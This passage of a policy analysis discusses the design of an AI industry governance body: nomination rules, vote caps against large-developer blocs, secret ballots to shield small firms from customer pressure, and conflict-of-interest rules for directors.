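Requiring signatures from two size classes would make the large firms find one signatory among the other 36 firms, which is not hard when 24 of those firms depend on the large firms' models. The requirement would affect small firms much more. It would rule out 11,122 of the 91,390 possible groups of four firms, and 10,626 of the excluded groups consist entirely of small firms. A better rule would let any four small firms nominate but cap the large firms at two signatures per petition.

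### If nobody nominates

At LF AI & Data, a group that supports open-source AI software, only the higher-paying Premier members can at first nominate people for two of the committees. If none does so within two weeks, the group extends the deadline by a week and lets General members be nominated as well (LF AI & Data Foundation, 2024).

That works if other members have suitable people, but in the 40-firm example everyone can already nominate. The body could name a fallback nominator, such as a national science academy, to propose two people for each empty public seat within 30 days.

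Developers could get around this by nominating one harmless candidate just before the deadline. The fallback should therefore apply whenever a seat has fewer than two candidates. If all five public seats were open in the same year and no firm nominated anyone, the academy would have to find ten candidates.

A serious search might cost several hundred thousand dollars, and the academy would need funding that didn't depend on the developers' goodwill. It would also gain a lot of power if firms got used to leaving the search to it. Members unhappy with its choices could still nominate their own candidates, but satisfied members would have no reason to look for others.

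### If the large firms act as a bloc

When votes depend on revenue, the four large developers can elect the whole board by agreeing on nine names. A cap would stop this. If no firm could have more votes than the average member would have without a cap, the large firms' share of the votes would fall from 74% to 27%. The Federal Home Loan Banks limit their biggest members in a similar way.

But the medium firms' share of the votes rises from 22% to 60%. The cloud and chip companies among them, which may profit from faster training, could then become the most powerful electors. If fees still depended on revenue, the large developers would pay 74% of the budget but hold 27% of the votes, and they might leave if membership were voluntary.

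Giving each firm one vote looks safer, but the large developers could still win a majority by recruiting friendly firms as members. With 33 new members on their side, they would have 37 of 73 votes. At the $10,000 that the Agentic AI Foundation charges its smallest new Silver members, those memberships would cost $330,000. Counting affiliated companies as one member would help, as would making new members wait a year before voting. But a year is a long time in AI, and the delay would also stop a new developer with good reason to challenge the established ones from voting.

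### If a developer pressures its customers

Suppose a small software firm pays a developer $20 million a year to use its model. A 10% price increase would cost the firm $2 million, probably far more than it could gain from a better director. Even without a threat from the developer, the firm would have reason not to vote for one of the developer's critics if it suspected that doing so would make its next contract more expensive.

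A secret ballot would help, but only if the results didn't reveal how any firm voted. If the body announced that all 24 small firms had voted for the same candidate, the developer would know how each of them voted. The body should publish only the winner's name. It could also let firms change their votes until the deadline, as Estonia does in its online elections, so that a screenshot would not prove a firm's final vote.

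Petitions need the same protection, since signing one is more visible than voting. An outside clerk could check them and announce only that there were enough signatures.

Secrecy would also hide how the most powerful firms had voted, as it does at PJM. Shareholders of a small firm could not check whether its managers had voted in the firm's interest or in return for a discount.

### If a rival nominates to gain information

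A developer might nominate one of its engineers to an industry seat mainly to learn when a competitor will launch its next model. A conflict rule could require directors to leave the room when the board discusses their employer or its competitors, and bar them from receiving the papers for that discussion.

If employees of developers and their suppliers hold the four industry seats, all four may have to recuse themselves whenever the board considers a particular model. The five public directors would then decide, and three of them could approve or stop a release. If the board needs five directors for a quorum, one absence would prevent any decision. Lowering the quorum to four for these cases would fix that, but the board would still lose the directors with the most experience of building such systems.

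The conflict rule would have to cover public directors too. A professor whose laboratory depends on a rival's computing power could pass on information as easily as the rival's own engineer. The body could also stop directors from working for any developer for a year after they leave. Their information about launches would be less valuable by the time they changed jobs, but the restriction might deter younger researchers who cannot spend a year away from the industry.
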